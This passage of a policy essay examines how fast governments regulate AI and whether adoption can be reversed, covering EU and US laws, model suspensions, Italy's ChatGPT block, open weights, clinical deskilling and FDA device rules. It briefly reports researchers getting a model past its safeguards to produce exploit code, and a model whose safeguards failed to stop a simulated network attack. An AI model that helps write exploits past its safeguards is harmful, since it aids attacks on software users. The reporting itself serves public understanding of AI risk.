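The duties for general-purpose models look less late if we count from ChatGPT's launch, because they began to apply two years and eight months later. But models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law published as the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed the high-risk duties. In its recitals, the legislators blamed the late arrival of technical standards and national authorities. Member states had to name their authorities by 2 August 2025. About a year later, the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* listed only eight countries that had notified the Commission of a contact point, three of them provisionally. The Commission itself published the code of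 practice for general-purpose models two months after the legal deadline, and it still had not issued its final guidance on reporting serious incidents, due in August 2025.

Much of the delay came after the politicians had agreed. The EU took 39 months to turn the proposal into law, and the high-risk duties for employment will take effect 40 months after that. A faster parliament could have shortened only part of the first period.

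The postponement also exempts more AI systems from the rules. A supplier that lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before the duties apply may keep selling the same type and model afterwards without meeting them, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. Many AI products will lose this exemption because they change often, but it still favours the systems that organisations adopted first and gives suppliers a reason not to change old designs.

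The Omnibus is evidence that legislatures can act quickly. The Commission proposed it in November 2025, and it was law by the end of July 2026, days before the old deadline for high-risk uses. During the negotiations, legislators added a ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or fake intimate images of real people without their consent. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026, little more than a year after the Commission's proposal. The harm was obvious and the product had few respectable defenders. But the harm wasn't new. DeepNude, an app that turned photographs of women into fake nudes, drew wide attention in 2019, so most of the delay came before anyone began drafting.

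### The American states and the White House

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law for developers of frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. California legislators first introduced a stricter bill, SB 1047, in February 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. He signed its successor, SB 53, on 29 September 2025 (California Governor's Office, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53*, 2025). SB 53 took effect in January 2026, 23 months after legislators introduced the first bill.

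New York's RAISE Act has taken about as long. Legislators introduced it in March 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on the understanding that they would amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". On 27 March 2026 she signed the amendments, which brought the law closer to California's. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

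Illinois followed with SB 315, which Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes as the first state law to require independent safety audits of frontier models. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), duties on disclosure and whistleblowers start on 1 January 2027, but those on safety frameworks and audits don't start until 1 January 2028. The firm considers the three laws a de facto national standard, because developers operate in those states as well as everywhere else. Dougherty (2026) reports that lawmakers put the three states' share of the American AI market at roughly 40%.

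Federal politicians have tried to stop states from regulating AI. A budget bill in the summer of 2025 included a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, but the Senate removed it, K-12 Dive reported. The moratorium would have blocked new limits from the only American legislatures that were passing any. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order to take control of AI regulation away from the states. PYMNTS's *New York Joins California in Setting AI Regulation Benchmarks* (2026) notes that Hochul signed the RAISE Act just over a week later. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, and Illinois also went ahead with regulation.

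The federal government's own measure is faster but weaker. On 29 September 2026, the president and the leaders of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's AI business) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). They agreed to set up internal controls on their models, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the work. Deadlines followed on 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies are to have the internal team and the auditor in place by 31 December 2026, and minimum standards for the controls by 31 January 2027. They also "will aim" to have the board committee meet by 31 January.

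The accord's first deadline comes three months after signature, which is faster than the EU or any of the three states managed. But the accord creates no legal requirements, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, and the president called it morally binding. It does say that laws might make sense later. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) says a federal task force must also report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days of a 4 October announcement. In effect, the companies have agreed to start on controls while the government is still studying the risks.

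These timetables give premise 2 mixed support. The quick measures, in California, New York and Washington, concern how developers build and monitor their models, so they would do little to stop a school or an insurer from relying on AI too soon. Among the measures described here, the EU's high-risk duties come closest to a general barrier to use, but they are also the slowest. California has been slow with some rules too. It postponed its AI Transparency Act before the act took effect, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025).

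Whether December 2027 is too late for the high-risk duties to take effect depends on the sector. If AI-assisted work in America keeps growing at its recent pace, it will reach a quarter of all work hours between 2031 and 2039. If Europe is similar, the duties will apply well before then. But the software company changed its working habits within ten months, faster than any legislature described here would have acted. Premise 2 is therefore well supported for fast adopters but unproven for the average sector, where adoption may be even slower than the rules.

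### The case for waiting

Some lawyers think that acting too quickly is the greater danger. In *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, a Lawfare article, Dickinson and Frazier (2025) argue that legislators who hurry get the details wrong, and that the errors last because firms build their business around the statute, a compliance industry develops an interest in keeping it, and inertia also holds it in place. Mistakes made in large markets also spread elsewhere. California's flammability rule for furniture became in effect a national standard, and it spread flame retardants whose possible toxicity people understood only later.

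Their main example from AI is the use of computing power as a measure of risk. SB 1047 and the original RAISE bill tied duties to the amount of computation used to train a model. Legislators meant to cover only the largest models, but as computing gets cheaper, more models pass a fixed threshold. Computation may also be a poor guide to danger.

Dickinson and Frazier would rather rely mostly on the common law, the principles that judges develop case by case. A court can ask whether a company took reasonable care without first defining "AI", and lawsuits reveal facts that nobody could have predicted before a product's release. Dickinson and Frazier concede that courts are sometimes slow but argue that slowness can be a virtue when the alternative is to entrench a mistake.

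The EU's 2021 draft of the AI Act supports part of the argument, since it shows how easily early legislators can misjudge what they are regulating. Later events give less support to the claim that statutes are hard to change. New York rewrote the RAISE Act before it took effect, and the EU amended the AI Act within two years of its entry into force. But both changes came before many firms had spent heavily on compliance, and the EU's mostly gave firms more time, which is easier to pass than a change that takes something away from them.

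There is a larger gap in the case for waiting. It counts the cost of rules that harden but says little about lock-in among adopters. If lock-in happens faster than statutes harden, waiting closes off more options than legislating does. If it happens slowly, Dickinson and Frazier are right that society can afford to learn first. The common law doesn't escape the problem either, because a court usually acts only after someone has suffered harm and can prove the cause, which are the first two steps of the delay. (How well liability works as a deterrent is a separate matter.)

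### Laws that wait for a condition

A legislature can also pass a law now that takes effect only if a stated condition is met. Skladany recommends this in *Adaptive AI Laws* for lawmakers who don't know whether it is too early to act. One of his proposals would start supplementary unemployment benefits or a universal wage if job losses mounted, and other policies, such as better sick leave, if jobs grew. Another would restrict children's access to AI if it proved bad for their education and fund its use in schools if it proved good. Some of his rules are sliding scales that tighten as models grow more powerful.

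Leading AI developers have promised to apply particular safeguards if a model gains a particular dangerous ability. Skladany finds these promises inadequate because they don't bind every developer, carry no penalties and leave each company to decide what is sufficient. Xavier recommends that public bodies use automatic triggers, so that a pattern of incidents could lead to an independent review or a system's suspension.

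Dickinson and Frazier accept conditional laws as a second best, but they would tie the condition to the government's readiness rather than to harm or adoption. Under their "sunrise clause", a law would start once the government could enforce it, for instance once an agency had enough expertise to evaluate a new model. They would pair this with a sunset clause, under which the law expires unless evidence justifies renewing it. Unlike a trigger tied to harm or adoption, which brings a rule forward when it becomes urgent, a readiness trigger can hold an urgent rule back. It also rewards a government, or an industry that helps write the standards, for being slow.

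The EU came close to trying the second kind. Under the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), which became the Omnibus, the high-risk duties would have started only after the Commission confirmed that standards or other guidance were available. CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI* explains that firms would then have had six months to comply for uses in areas such as employment, and twelve for regulated products. To prevent endless delay, the proposal also set latest start dates in December 2027 and August 2028. Committees of the European Parliament voted 101 to 9 against the mechanism in March 2026 because it created too much uncertainty, according to PPC Land's *EU AI Act gets its first real haircut* (2026). The final law uses the proposal's latest dates as fixed start dates, which gives firms certainty by removing any chance that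 the duties will start sooner.

Skladany expects conditional laws to make regulation more predictable, because developers would know in advance what will happen if a condition is met. The committees objected that firms would not know when the condition would be met. A trigger that anyone can track, such as a published statistic, would partly address this objection, but one that depends on an official's decision would not.

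How early a law's trigger fires matters as much as having one. Suppose again that adoption climbs from 10% to 90% in four years, and that a law already on the books takes one year to phase in. If the law is triggered at 10% adoption, adoption will have reached 25% by the time it has phased in, compared with 90% for the law that took four years. If it is triggered by a harm that shows up only when half the market has adopted, adoption will have reached 75%. Job losses may well be such a late trigger, since employers can rely on AI for some time before they cut staff. A trigger based on adoption itself would fire sooner, but legislators would have to specify how to measure adoption. A law set to start when half of American workers used AI for their jobs would already apply under the Census Bureau's household figure of 55%, but not under Pew's 38%.

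## Whether adoption can be reversed

Premise 3 is that deep adoption is hard to reverse.

Lock-in is one possible reason, though the term is fairly narrow. Suppose an office would gain *a* over the next few years from working with AI and *b* from working without it, and changing back would cost *c*. The office is locked in if *b* exceeds *a* by less than *c*, so that changing back isn't worth the cost. If *a* is larger than *b*, the office keeps AI because it prefers to, and a law against that use would cost it the lost benefit, *a* − *b*, plus *c*. Reversal can therefore be hard without lock-in. This is likely to be common where AI causes an externality, since the adopters are content and the harm falls on someone else.

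AI use may become hard to undo. Nobody can recall published weights, and firms may no longer have the staff and procedures to go back. People may have lost the skills they would need, or never learned them. Users and suppliers may also campaign to keep AI in use.

### Increasing returns

In 1989 the economist W. Brian Arthur showed how people who choose freely can end up locked in to one technology. In his model, adopters arrive one at a time in random order and choose between two technologies, A and B. Half prefer A and half prefer B, but each technology also becomes more attractive to everyone as more people adopt it, which economists call increasing returns to adoption.

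Someone who prefers B by *g*, and who gains *s* from each earlier adopter of the technology they choose, will choose A once A's lead in adopters is greater than *g*/*s*. If *g* is 10 and *s* is 0.5, any lead above 20 is enough. From then on everybody chooses A and the lead can only grow. The chance order in which people arrive decides which technology wins, and the winner may be the one that serves people worse in the long run.

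AI plausibly has increasing returns to adoption. Colleagues share methods that work, software firms build connections to popular tools, and alternatives disappear as customers leave. A translation agency, for example, needs a minimum amount of work to stay open. But in Arthur's analysis adopters get locked in to one of two competing technologies, whereas much of what people learn and build around one AI model also works with another. Increasing returns could therefore make it hard for an office to stop using AI, even if it can still switch between AI models.

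### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two share the same model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to partners in Project Glasswing, a defensive cybersecurity programme. Researchers at Amazon soon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how a vulnerability could be exploited.

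The US government responded on 12 June with an export-control directive that barred foreign nationals from both models, even if they lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Anthropic received the directive at 5:21pm Eastern time, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Willison (2026), whose script was sending Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute, lost access at 9:59pm, just over four and a half hours after the directive arrived. He got an error message with instructions to use Opus 4.8, the strongest Claude model still available.

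On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 began to return on 1 July with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests than before.

Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, point out that businesses and governments in allied countries lost access to Fable 5 without warning or contractual remedy. Business Standard's *Fable 5 shutdown exposes geopolitics of AI access, risks of dependence* quotes an Indian chief executive who thought companies could no longer assume that the best technology stays available to anyone who licenses it. These worries about the future are reasonable, but the immediate loss was smaller because the model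 was three days old and Anthropic's other models kept running.

Programmers, at least, coped easily with the suspension. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) compared 297 developers who had used Fable 5 in those three days with 8,908 who had used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5. While Fable 5 was available, 82.3% of the first group's AI-assisted pull requests named it. During the suspension, 0.9% did, and 74.6% named Opus 4.8. The developers opened 5.0 pull requests a day during the suspension, compared with 4.8 before the launch. Access to Fable 5 raised the share of pull requests merged within a week by an estimated 1.4 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval was −1.4 to +4.3, so the true effect may well be zero.

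That measure could hardly have shown that one model was better, because over 90% of the pull requests were merged within a week anyway and the developers approved nearly all of them themselves. The result is better evidence that work continued than that the two models were equally good. Hua's explanation is that developers mostly give AI tasks that the older model could already do.

After Fable 5 came back, only 26.9% of the group's pull requests named it. Developers may have found they didn't need it, but it had also become less convenient. Subscribers could use only half their weekly allowance on it, and according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, some users complained that it now restricted more coding tasks.

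### Italy's block on ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT at the start of April 2023, four months after its launch, because it saw no legal basis for OpenAI's mass collection of personal data. The authority lifted the block late that month, after OpenAI responded to its concerns.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, compared the output of over 36,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain in the four working days before Italy blocked ChatGPT and the four after. They treated any change in Italy that did not occur in the other countries as the effect of the block. Overall, Italian users' output did not change significantly. Their chance of closing an issue (a reported bug or a request) on a given day fell by 0.45 percentage points, against an average of about 1.4%. Less experienced users did better without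 ChatGPT. They were about 10% more likely to produce something on each of the first two working days after the block, and project owners accepted a larger share of their changes. The economists suggest that ChatGPT had been giving beginners faulty code or distracting them.

*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), an earlier version of the study, reported a much more dramatic result, a fall of around 50% in Italian developers' output in the first two working days. That figure covers only releases of finished software by users who listed an employer or other organisation. These users made a release on about 2.4% of days to begin with, and the study's broader measures of their output showed no significant change.

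Many Italians got around the block within days. Google searches rose sharply for VPNs, which can make a user appear to be in another country. Use of Tor, a network that hides a user's location, also jumped. TechRadar's *VPN downloads skyrocket following Italy ChatGPT ban* reports a 400% rise in VPN traffic, but that figure is a VPN company's estimate. Programmers could also still use GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that runs on OpenAI's technology. The study therefore measures what happened in the first week of a block that some people bypassed and that left other AI tools available.

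The effects on finance look larger. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, by Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, found that bid-ask spreads, the gaps between what buyers offer and sellers ask for a share, widened in Italy during the block. Mirova's summary of the paper, which has the same title, adds that Italian firms with more exposure to generative AI underperformed by about 8.7%. *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, also by Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, found that analysts in Italy used less AI and issued fewer earnings forecasts than foreign analysts who covered the same firms.

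The 8.7% is far more than a month without ChatGPT could plausibly cost. If a firm's shares are worth 15 times its annual profit, losing a month's profit would lower their value by about 0.6%. Investors may have expected a longer or wider ban, or the exposed firms may have done badly for other reasons. The fall in the number of forecasts analysts made is better evidence of dependence, because it reflects work that people didn't do. The analysts had come to rely on ChatGPT within four months, and VPNs and rival products did not fully make up for its loss.

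Each withdrawal removed one product but did not stop people from using AI. To end AI use in a line of work, a government would have to act against all the substitutes at once, or ban the use itself and enforce the ban among users. The American order targeted foreigners but cut off everyone, because Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign. A developer would find it even harder to cut off only the customers who use a general-purpose model to screen job applicants.

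### Weights that nobody can recall

Anthropic could cut off Fable 5's users in one evening because the model ran only on computers that Anthropic or its cloud partners controlled. The developer of an open-weight model can't do this, since anyone who has downloaded the weights can keep running them. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) cites a security researcher who points out that governments have generally failed to restrict software exports, as with encryption in the 1990s.

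Open weights can also make it pointless to recall a hosted model. Anthropic gave other models the task from the Amazon report, and every one it tested could produce the same exploit demonstration, including Kimi K2.7 from Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer known for open-weight models. Anthropic stood to benefit from that result, and the government may have been worried about more than one example. But if the result is right, the order removed a hosted model while the ability that prompted the order remained available from a developer outside American control.

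Open-weight models still trail the best closed ones. Moonshot announced Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, on 16 July 2026 and scheduled the release of its weights for later that month. Woodward and Rogoyski report that British and American government institutes tested it on a simulated corporate network, where a complete break-in took 32 steps. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. But it completed the attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying.

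The size of such models gives governments some control. Storing 2.8 trillion parameters takes about 1.4 terabytes even at four bits each, far more than an office computer can hold in memory. Most organisations would so need to rent access from a hosting company, and a government can order that company to stop providing it. A ban could end most ordinary use of a large open-weight model in one country, but it would not stop a criminal group or a foreign state with its own machines.

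### Staff and procedures

Neither withdrawal tests premise 3 directly. Fable 5 had been available for three days and ChatGPT for four months, so few firms could have reorganised around either.

The software company where programmers nearly doubled their output with AI is a more relevant case. If it lost its AI tools, it would probably return to about its old output. That would hurt the company, but the people who used to write and check the code are presumably still there. A company that had used the same gain to halve its staff would first have to recruit and train replacements, perhaps while its competitors were looking for the same people.

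A firm can lose the ability to go back to its old procedure even if it dismisses no one. Suppose a hospital hands the sorting of referrals to AI and keeps all its clerks, but 15% of them leave each year through normal turnover. After five years, 44% of those who knew the old procedure remain (0.85⁵ ≈ 0.44), and they are out of practice. The hospital could train new clerks in the old procedure and hold regular rehearsals, but this costs money every year and is useful only if the hospital has to go back. A manager under pressure to save money therefore has little reason to pay for it, however much it might benefit patients.

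### Lost skills

Some of the best measurements of how using AI affects people's skill come from colonoscopy. Doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer, and AI software marks suspicious spots on the screen. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, reviews a Polish study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four centres. When the doctors worked without AI, the share of examinations in which they found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% in the three months before the centres introduced the software to 22.4% in the three months after.

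This result describes the unaided work of doctors who use AI regularly, because the centres were still using the software for some patients. It is often misread as describing doctors who have had AI taken away. Whether doctors could recover their skill if the software were removed permanently is a slightly different question.

The comparison was also observational, so the patients in the two periods may have differed. The later group included more men, who have more adenomas. This should have raised the rate, which makes the result more convincing. But Zhou notes that the study did not report how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which could matter a great deal. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence that clinicians lose skill.

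In a Norwegian trial, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) did take the software away. They followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and reported the results in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. They counted the examinations that found at least one polyp (a growth that may or may not be an adenoma) of 5 millimetres or more.

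| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between doctors, neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before. This is reassuring, but it does not refute the Polish result. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland. The inexperienced doctors' results are harder to interpret because these doctors would normally have improved over the roughly year and a half between the first and last phases. That improvement could hide some lasting harm from AI.

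Doctors who train with AI from the start might never acquire the skill, though the little evidence there is suggests otherwise. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who trained with the software did better in their later colonoscopies than those who trained conventionally, but the study covered only six doctors.

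Detection software may erode skills less than AI that does a whole task. A doctor who uses it still steers the instrument, watches the screen and decides what to remove, while someone who asks a model for a finished contract gets much less practice at drafting.

### Users and suppliers who want to keep it

Suppliers already use the size of their customer base as an argument against recalls. In its statement on the day of the suspension, Anthropic objected to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people". But it obeyed the order that day and said governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair process set out in law. OpenAI delayed the full launch of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request, but CNA reports that its chief executive, Sam Altman, disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers".

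Users can organise quickly too. A week after Fable 5 returned, Anthropic was about to remove it from ordinary subscriptions and charge for it by usage. Subscribers protested online, and the company extended their access by several days, according to Android Authority's *Fable 5's second act on Claude ends today* (2026). This is a small case, and the subscribers were pressing a company rather than a legislature. It is also unclear how much pressure contributed to the end of the export controls, because Anthropic had strengthened its safeguards by then.

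Lobbying of this kind depends more on how many people use AI than on how much they rely on it. People who use a chatbot for an hour a week could manage without it but would still object to losing it, and they far outnumber the organisations that couldn't function without AI. Political resistance to a rule may therefore build well before a sector reaches *D*. The many Americans who told Pew that AI was advancing too fast might offset this resistance, but people who stand to lose a tool they use every day usually have a stronger reason to organise than people who are uneasy about AI in general.

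## Existing sector rules and the uses they miss

Legislators who want to restrict an AI product that people already use have to overcome those users' objections. A rule that was in force before the product arrived avoids this problem and makes *R* zero for the uses it covers. Several industries have such rules, so for barriers to use, how much of premise 4 still holds depends on which uses the rules don't cover.

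### Barriers already in place

Regulators certify an aircraft's design, including software that affects safety, before airlines may carry passengers in it. Licensing laws reserve certain work, such as prescribing drugs or representing clients in court, for people who have qualified and can lose their licence. These laws limit who may take responsibility for a decision, but usually not which tools that person consults, so a doctor may ask a chatbot for a diagnosis and then sign the prescription. Procurement rules require hospitals and public bodies to check a supplier's security and handling of personal data before signing a contract.

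In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews most of the riskier medical devices before they go on sale. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains that most AI devices count as moderate-risk, and that their makers usually have to show a new device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. The FDA has authorised about 1,450 AI devices since 1995, apparently none of them generative.

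One recent example is Bayesian Health's early-warning tool for sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the organs and can kill. The software reads 115 items from a patient's electronic record and alerts staff if the risk is high. The summary published by the FDA (2026) lists tests of the code, its security, whether staff could use it safely, and how it handled missing data. The company then checked the tool's flags against 7,732 hospital visits, with doctors deciding which of the doubtful cases were sepsis. It had set targets of flagging over 80% of sepsis cases and leaving over 80% of other visits unflagged, with the whole 95% confidence interval above 80% for each. The tool met the second target, leaving 89.5% of other visits unflagged, but missed the first, flagging 79.4% of sepsis cases with an interval that went down to 74.2%. The FDA still cleared it, based on the evidence as a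 whole.

The review took 420 days, from 6 March 2025 to 30 April 2026, according to the FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* database. But some hospitals were using the system well before the review began. CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis* describes a 2022 study at five hospitals, in which sepsis patients were 18% less likely to die when clinicians acted on the alerts. If the alerts caused that difference, the wait for clearance harmed patients at hospitals without the system.

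Bank regulators rely on banks to check their own models. Guidance from 2011 told banks to validate a model, such as one that scores loan applications, before relying on it, and to monitor it afterwards. Regulators don't approve each model, so its use is delayed only for as long as the bank takes to validate it. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced the 2011 document in April and is mainly for banks with over $30 billion in assets. According to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*, the earlier version applied to all banks.

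The regulators also chose to leave generative AI and AI agents out of the new guidance for now, calling them "novel and rapidly evolving", according to American Banker. A conventional model that scores loan applications still falls under the guidance, but a general assistant that summarises the same applications for a loan officer does not. Banks remain answerable for unsafe practices and breaches of other laws, and KPMG expects the regulators to ask for information on generative AI.

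### Products without a declared purpose

Device law applies to a product according to its intended purpose. Under the American statute, software is a device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. Bayesian Health's tool clearly qualifies, since the company sells it to hospitals for its one function. The developer of a general assistant declares no particular purpose. The same model drafts letters, fixes spreadsheets and answers questions about a rash, and the developer can truthfully say it did not build the model to diagnose rashes.

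People still ask chatbots for medical advice. Gottfried and colleagues list it among the uses that a quarter or fewer of American adults reported in the February 2026 Pew survey. Even a share well below a quarter would mean tens of millions of people.

OpenAI came closer to declaring a medical purpose in January 2026, when it launched ChatGPT Health. Users can upload their health records, ask what a test result means and prepare for an appointment. OpenAI said in its announcement that the product "is not intended for diagnosis or treatment". Bayesian Health had to give the FDA evidence for its sepsis tool and a plan for monitoring it after release, and only licensed professionals may use the tool. OpenAI had to submit nothing, and its users need no training. The sepsis tool also works from measurements and notes in the hospital's records, while a chatbot's answer may depend on how well a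 worried person describes a symptom.

The Petrie-Flom Center's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices* (2026) argues that the disclaimer shouldn't settle whether a chatbot is a medical device. The FDA may infer a product's purpose from its advertising, its design and what the maker knows about its use. OpenAI knows that people ask ChatGPT about their health, so the article argues that if the company doesn't stop them from seeking a diagnosis, diagnosis is part of what it intends. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) gives this argument some support. It exempts some software that advises health professionals, but says that software giving recommendations to patients meets the definition of a device.

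But the same reasoning could make every general assistant that answers questions about symptoms a medical device. The FDA would then have to review products that do thousands of other things and change several times a year. It assesses a device at one point in time and generally requires a new submission for significant changes, unless it has already approved the maker's plan for them. If a review took as long as Bayesian Health's, the developer could replace the version under review before the review ended. Developers could avoid this by making their chatbots refuse to discuss symptoms, but people who can't easily see a doctor would lose a source of advice, some of it good.

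The FDA has not yet decided how to regulate generative AI in medical devices. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper on the subject, with comments due by 19 October. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA's paper doesn't specify which generative functions count as devices, and that formal policy may be months or years away. The FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 but didn't issue final guidance on planned changes to such devices until August 2025, although it had accepted individual plans since 2020.

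In its new paper, the FDA says reviewers might assess the competence of generative devices with open-ended uses through benchmark tests followed by confirmation in clinical use, an approach loosely inspired by how physicians train and qualify. This would help with products that come in for review, but not with those whose developers say they have no medical purpose.

European law gives the maker's description even more weight. The EU's 2017 Medical Device Regulation defines a device's intended purpose by what the manufacturer says on the label and in the instructions, promotional material and clinical evaluation. A general assistant whose developer disclaims diagnosis would therefore seem to fall outside the regulation, unless its advertising suggests otherwise. The AI Act's duties for AI in medical devices would then not apply to it either.

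### Use that the employer has not approved

Procurement rules apply only when an organisation buys something. A nurse whose hospital has approved no chatbot can still paste a patient's notes into a free one on a phone. The hospital can block the website on its own computers, but it can discipline staff who break the rules only if it finds out.

Evidence on how often organisations lose control in this way is thin. IT Brew's *The industry wants AI to slow down* reports two surveys. In one, from the software company ABBYY, 60% of US companies said they were adopting AI faster than they could govern it. In the other, which Ernst & Young published in September 2026, 47% of American AI leaders said their organisation had bypassed its AI governance process for urgent deployments. Both firms sell products or services to companies adopting AI, so they have some interest in the result. The 47% figure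 also doesn't show whether an organisation bypassed its process once or does so every week.

Neither figure counts employees who use AI without telling anyone. The 47% refers to organisations that skipped their own checks, which is a different and arguably worse failure, since the people responsible for the checks bypassed them. The surveys of workers don't provide this count either, because their headline figures combine approved and unapproved use. A useful survey would be anonymous and separate employees whose employer forbids a tool from those whose employer has no policy. It would also record what they put into the tool, since a nurse who pastes in patient notes is taking a greater risk than one who asks for help with a rota.

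Workplace rules probably do hold back some use. Bick and colleagues suggested them as one reason why so few receptionists use AI.

### Whether the barriers hold where the stakes are highest

Defenders of the present system can reply that most of the gaps are where a mistake does limited harm. A chatbot can't sign a prescription or certify an aircraft. The FDA's January 2026 guidance still treats software that reads scans, plans radiotherapy or warns of sepsis as a medical device. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that risky uses are held back until there is evidence of safety.

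However, the FDA no longer intends to enforce device rules against some software that gives a professional a single recommendation, such as a particular antibiotic, where only one option is clinically appropriate. According to the National Law Review, the agency also removed most of its wording on software for time-critical decisions, though sepsis alarms remain on its list of devices. It is unclear whether the absence of authorised generative devices shows that the rules work. Unsafe products may have stayed off the market, or developers may have sold similar products without declaring a medical purpose.

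The reply also measures stakes by the harm one mistake can do. Similarly, the framework proposed in the FDA's discussion paper rates risk by how far the software directs or takes action and by the consequences of a wrong output, but not by the number of users. Suppose a hospital tool seriously harms one in 1,000 of the 10,000 patients it assesses, while a chatbot seriously harms one in 100,000 of the 50 million people who ask it about their health. The tool is a hundred times as dangerous per person, but it harms 10 people and the chatbot harms 500. These numbers are invented, and a fair comparison would also count the people each product helps, but the example shows how a barrier around the uses with the highest risk per person could miss most of the harm.

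### The Epic sepsis model

Even in hospitals, an AI product can spread before anyone outside the company has tested it properly. In 2018, Epic Systems, whose records software is the most common in American hospitals, released a model for predicting sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals were using it when Wong, Otles and colleagues tested it on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2021).

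A study measured how often Epic's sepsis model gave a patient who developed sepsis a higher score than one who did not. Epic had reported 76% to 83%, but the study found 63%, where guessing would achieve 50%. When the model raised an alert, the patient had a 12% chance of having sepsis later in the stay. Malcom explains in *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that much of the disagreement was about definitions. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset from when clinicians intervened, so the model had learned partly to predict what doctors already suspected.

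The gap in the rules for Epic's model came from a 2016 law, which exempted some software that advises clinicians but left the boundary unclear. This gap differs from the one for general-purpose AI, because the model's purpose was never in doubt. TechTarget reported that FDA guidance issued in September 2022 listed sepsis predictors among the tools the agency should regulate. By then the model had been on sale for four years, and the guidance was not binding. CIDRAP describes Bayesian Health's 2026 clearance as the first for an AI early-warning system for sepsis. If that is right, Epic's model was used in hundreds of hospitals for years without clearance.

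Epic released a second version in November 2022, which hospitals can train on their own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. The new version scored between 82% and 92% on the measure that had come out at 63% in Michigan, and the old one scored between 65% and 84%. The new version still raises many false alarms. When its threshold was set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. The study did not examine whether either version saves lives.

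By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version. More than 100 organisations still used the old one, four years after the Michigan study and nearly three years after a better replacement became available. The researchers wanted to run both versions silently, so that alerts would not influence doctors, but could not because the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care. The sector came to rely on a weak tool before its regulator had clarified the rules, as the firebreak argument predicts, though this took years and involved a much narrower kind of AI.

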